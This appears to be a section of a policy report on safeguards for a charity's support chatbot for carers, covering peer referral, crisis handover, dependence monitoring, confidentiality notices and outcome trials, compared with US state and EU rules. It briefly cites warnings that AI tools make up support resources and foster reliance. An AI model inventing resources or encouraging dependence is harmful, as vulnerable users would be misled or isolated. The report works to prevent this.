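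Staff could test the register in two ways. They could trace each of 200 stories that the chatbot has shown to users back to a consent record, and treat even one untraceable story as a serious fault. They could also withdraw a dummy story and measure how long the chatbot keeps showing it.

The charity should also make sure that the chatbot doesn't show only hopeful stories. The therapist experiments suggest that such stories may help, but they measured impressions, not recovery. No chatbot law requires any of these safeguards. European data-protection law does give special protection to health information, and a carer's story usually contains health information about somebody else.

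### A human peer, offered early

Most chatbots mention other people when a user seems to be in danger. By then the user may want a crisis team more than a fellow carer, who could have helped weeks earlier. The charity's chatbot should offer to connect users with a peer in the first few conversations, and again when they want something a peer is best placed to give, such as proof that guilt eases or advice on a particular care home. Goel and colleagues recommend this kind of referral when a concern depends on lived experience.

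A chatbot's offer to put a user in touch with a carer should be easy to accept, because few of the planned meetings in the ENRICH trial took place. It should also let the user choose the carer. The chatbot could show short self-descriptions from three carers, help the user write a first message, and send it only if the user agrees.

The charity could test the offer by making it early to a random half of new users and only on request to the others, then, after two months, counting how many in each half had exchanged messages with a carer. Counting clicks on the link would be easier but much less informative. Varadarajan and colleagues found a correlation between such suggestions and contacting a trusted person, which gives some reason to expect an effect but doesn't prove one.

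Referring users to other help often achieves little when there is nobody to refer them to. The same survey suggests that many people turn to AI because they have nobody they trust or can't get professional help in time. Sending such a person to a clinic with a six-month wait may end the conversation without helping them.

That objection is stronger against a list of telephone numbers than against a charity that has its own carers. The charity still has to work out how much support it can supply. If it has 1,000 users and 5% accept a half-hour call each week, with 15 minutes for notes after each call, the work takes about 38 hours a week, or one full-time post. If 20% accept, it takes 150 hours, or about four posts, not counting supervision. A forum can support more people with the same staff time because its members help one another, and Li's students needed little more than an introduction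 to start talking.

The chatbot should offer only support that is available. If the next open slot for a call is nine days away, it should say so and suggest the forum in the meantime. Swarbrick warns that AI tools can make up resources, so the chatbot should suggest only services from a list that staff have checked. Someone should regularly call every number on that list. No rule requires a deployer to offer human peers. California's law for children comes closest, because it will prohibit chatbots from discouraging a child from telling a suitable adult about a danger.

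### A crisis handover with staff behind it

A charity that runs a support chatbot has to decide who will read its alerts at night, how they may respond, and what the chatbot will tell the user in the meantime. If nobody is on duty, the chatbot should say so and connect the user to a helpline that is open.

Drills are the best test of how quickly users reach a human. Staff could pose as users, send scripted messages at random hours, including some ambiguous ones, and time the wait. The charity should look at the slowest replies, since an average can conceal them. If staff answer nine alerts in five minutes each and the tenth after six hours, the average is about 40 minutes.

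The laws require much less. New York requires "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts, and both states require a referral to a crisis service such as a hotline. Neither requires operators to employ anyone who can respond. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that Adam's Law will require operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But when the danger is credible and imminent, the text of the law lets operators either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a quick way to connect to a helpline.

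New York's law for children could prohibit safety features that rely on earlier signs of danger, such as OpenAI's notes. It forbids a chatbot to use anything about a child's mental health that it learned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session, with no exception for safety. California's limits on memory exempt information needed for a child's safety. New York's attorney general can write regulations under the law and should promptly use them to settle whether chatbots may use such information to protect children.

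The evidence for handing users over to staff is moderate at best. The trials with the best results had clinicians supporting the chatbot, but none compared the same chatbot with and without them. Handovers can fail if reviewers tire of false alarms or users learn to avoid the words that trigger them.

### Watching for dependence and shrinking contact

A user may come to rely on the chatbot and see less of other people without realising it, and the charity may not notice either. The charity can't tell from message counts alone, because a carer may write more during a bad month and less when she is well. It could ask users once a week how many people they had talked to about something that mattered to them.

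A single low answer about how many people a user talked to that week means little. If someone normally talks to five people a week and the number varies by chance (following a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts), it will be two or fewer in about one week in eight. Three such weeks in a row would happen by chance only about once in 500 times, so they would be a better reason to act. The chatbot should then ask about the change and offer company, because cutting the user off could take away their only support.

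The charity can't tell from individual answers whether the chatbot caused the change. That would take a randomised comparison of new forum members with and without the chatbot. The charity should also avoid features that reward heavy use, such as daily streaks.

From July 2027, California will limit children's chatbot use by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, and will turn off push notifications, unless a parent changes the settings. These limits are easy to check, but there is little evidence on whether they increase children's contact with other people. The state will also bar chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support. That rule is hard to apply to a charity's chatbot that is meant to give teenagers emotional support, because it is hard to distinguish offering support from encouraging reliance.

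### Confidentiality limits, before the user confides

People often assume that nobody reads what they tell a machine. The charity should correct this before the first message, in words short enough to read in distress:

> Our staff may read your messages if our software detects signs that you could be in danger. They may then contact you, or call an ambulance if they know where you are. We delete your messages after 90 days, and nobody uses them to train AI.

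Every sentence must be true of both the charity and the company that supplies the model. The charity should also specify in its contracts what happens to the messages if a supplier is sold or goes bankrupt, as Character.AI's maker has.

The charity could test the notice by asking new users to say in their own words who might read their messages. If a quarter of them get it wrong, the notice has failed, even if everyone clicked "I agree". Privacy laws in many places require some kind of notice, but a long policy behind a link wouldn't pass this test. Adam's Law will require operators to warn children with linked accounts that a parent may be told about signs of danger. The chatbot laws in New York and California have no such rule for adults.

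Some people who fear what would happen if they told a professional will read the notice and leave out what matters most. Without the notice, though, they would confide under a false belief, and those who found out later might not confide in anyone again.

### Paid people with lived experience in design and oversight

People who have used services can notice failures that engineers and clinicians miss. In *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026) used comic strips to ask 16 peer support workers and 10 service users about a planned AI system at a New Jersey organisation run by people with lived experience. Participants pointed out that a model's general suggestions often don't fit local conditions. They also worried that it could disturb the trust between worker and client, or gradually take over judgements that people with experience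 should make. In response, Peng and colleagues propose an approach they call "lived-experience-in-the-loop".

In a policy paper in *Psychiatric Services*, Swarbrick and the researcher Nev Jones recommend that organisations define AI's role as a supporting one, set out what to do when something the AI wrote leads to a crisis, and train peer workers in ethics and in using the tools. They also distinguish peer support that a human leads with help from AI from chatbots that act as "peers" on their own. The American Psychological Association's advisory is about replacing professionals, so a service could follow it and still have nobody with lived experience involved.

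For the charity, this means paying a small group of carers to write and grade test messages, read samples of conversations (with users' permission) and decide what counts as a good reply. The carers should be able to stop a release, because if they can only comment, staff under pressure will find it easy to launch anyway. A public record of each objection and the charity's response would show whether the group has any influence.

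The group's experience may also be too narrow. For example, carers whose parents had good care homes may not recognise what goes wrong in bad ones. Members who read distressing conversations need supervision, as peer workers do. Nobody has shown in a trial that involving people with lived experience makes a chatbot's users better off. The argument for involving them is that they can judge things no one else on the team can. No rule requires operators to do so. Adam's Law will require them to describe any child safety experts they consulted, but not to consult young people who have been in distress.

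### Outcome studies with a human comparison

A deployer that describes its chatbot as a substitute for peer support should compare the two. The large trial with four groups is too large for one charity to run, but several could share it, using the same questionnaires and a university team to analyse the results. The comparison group should get support from real carers rather than be put on a waiting list.

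The charities should register the main outcomes before the trial starts, and their contract with the chatbot's supplier should let the university publish without the supplier's approval. Someone outside the team should then compare the paper with the register, because discrepancies like those in the Kai trial are easy to miss. A charity that has spent its savings on a chatbot will find it hard to publish a bad result, so before it knows the results, it should publicly commit to publishing them.

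From July 2027, California operators must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. A rise could mean that more users are in danger, that detection has improved, or that the chatbot shows a helpline number whenever a user sounds sad. The audits under Adam's Law will check whether operators comply but won't measure whether children are better off, and operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032.

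The table compares the nine safeguards with the rules in California, New York and the EU. In California and New York, users will generally count as children if the operator hasn't established their age.

| Safeguard | Required for adults? | Required for children? |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users it is an AI | New York: daily and every three hours. California and the EU: where it isn't clear | Yes, and repeatedly in California from July 2027 |
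| No invented experience | No specific rule | Largely, in New York from January 2027 and California from July 2027 |
| Real accounts with consent and origin | Not in chatbot laws | Not in chatbot laws |
| Early offer of a human peer | No | No |
| Staffed crisis handover | No, only a referral | No, but in California a parental alert or a direct link to a helpline |
| Watching for dependence | No | No, but California will set time limits |
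| Confidentiality limits stated first | Only through general privacy law | Partly, in California |
| Paid people with lived experience | No | No |
| Outcome study with a human comparison | No | No |

### Do strict rules push people to unguarded tools?

Critics of strict rules argue that a careful chatbot will lose users to careless ones. If the charity's chatbot interrupts people with notices and refuses to act as a friend, they can switch to a companion app that does neither. According to Lecher, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, similarly warned that a social media law would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". California's governor signed that law on the same day as Adam's Law.

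People leave tools that are awkward to use. In Kuta's trial, they probably left the purpose-built app because of its fixed format and an extra step at the start, which are unrelated to honesty. Most British adults who get emotional support from AI already use general assistants, so a rule that also covers those assistants, as New York's law for children does, leaves fewer exempt tools to switch to. OpenAI supported Adam's Law, which suggests that a large company can accept such rules, but a small charity may find them harder to afford.

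The objection is strongest against Illinois's law. A company that offers AI therapy with clinicians watching for danger may have to leave the state, while a general assistant not advertised as therapy stays available to the same people. Researchers could check whether people have switched to general assistants by comparing how many in Illinois and in neighbouring states used them for emotional support before and after August 2025.

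Most of the nine safeguards cost the deployer money but require nothing from users, so they give people little reason to leave. The crisis handover is the main exception, because someone who is afraid of being sent to hospital may prefer a tool that alerts nobody. The charity can lower that risk by having its staff contact the user before alerting anyone else, whenever there is time, and by telling users this in advance.
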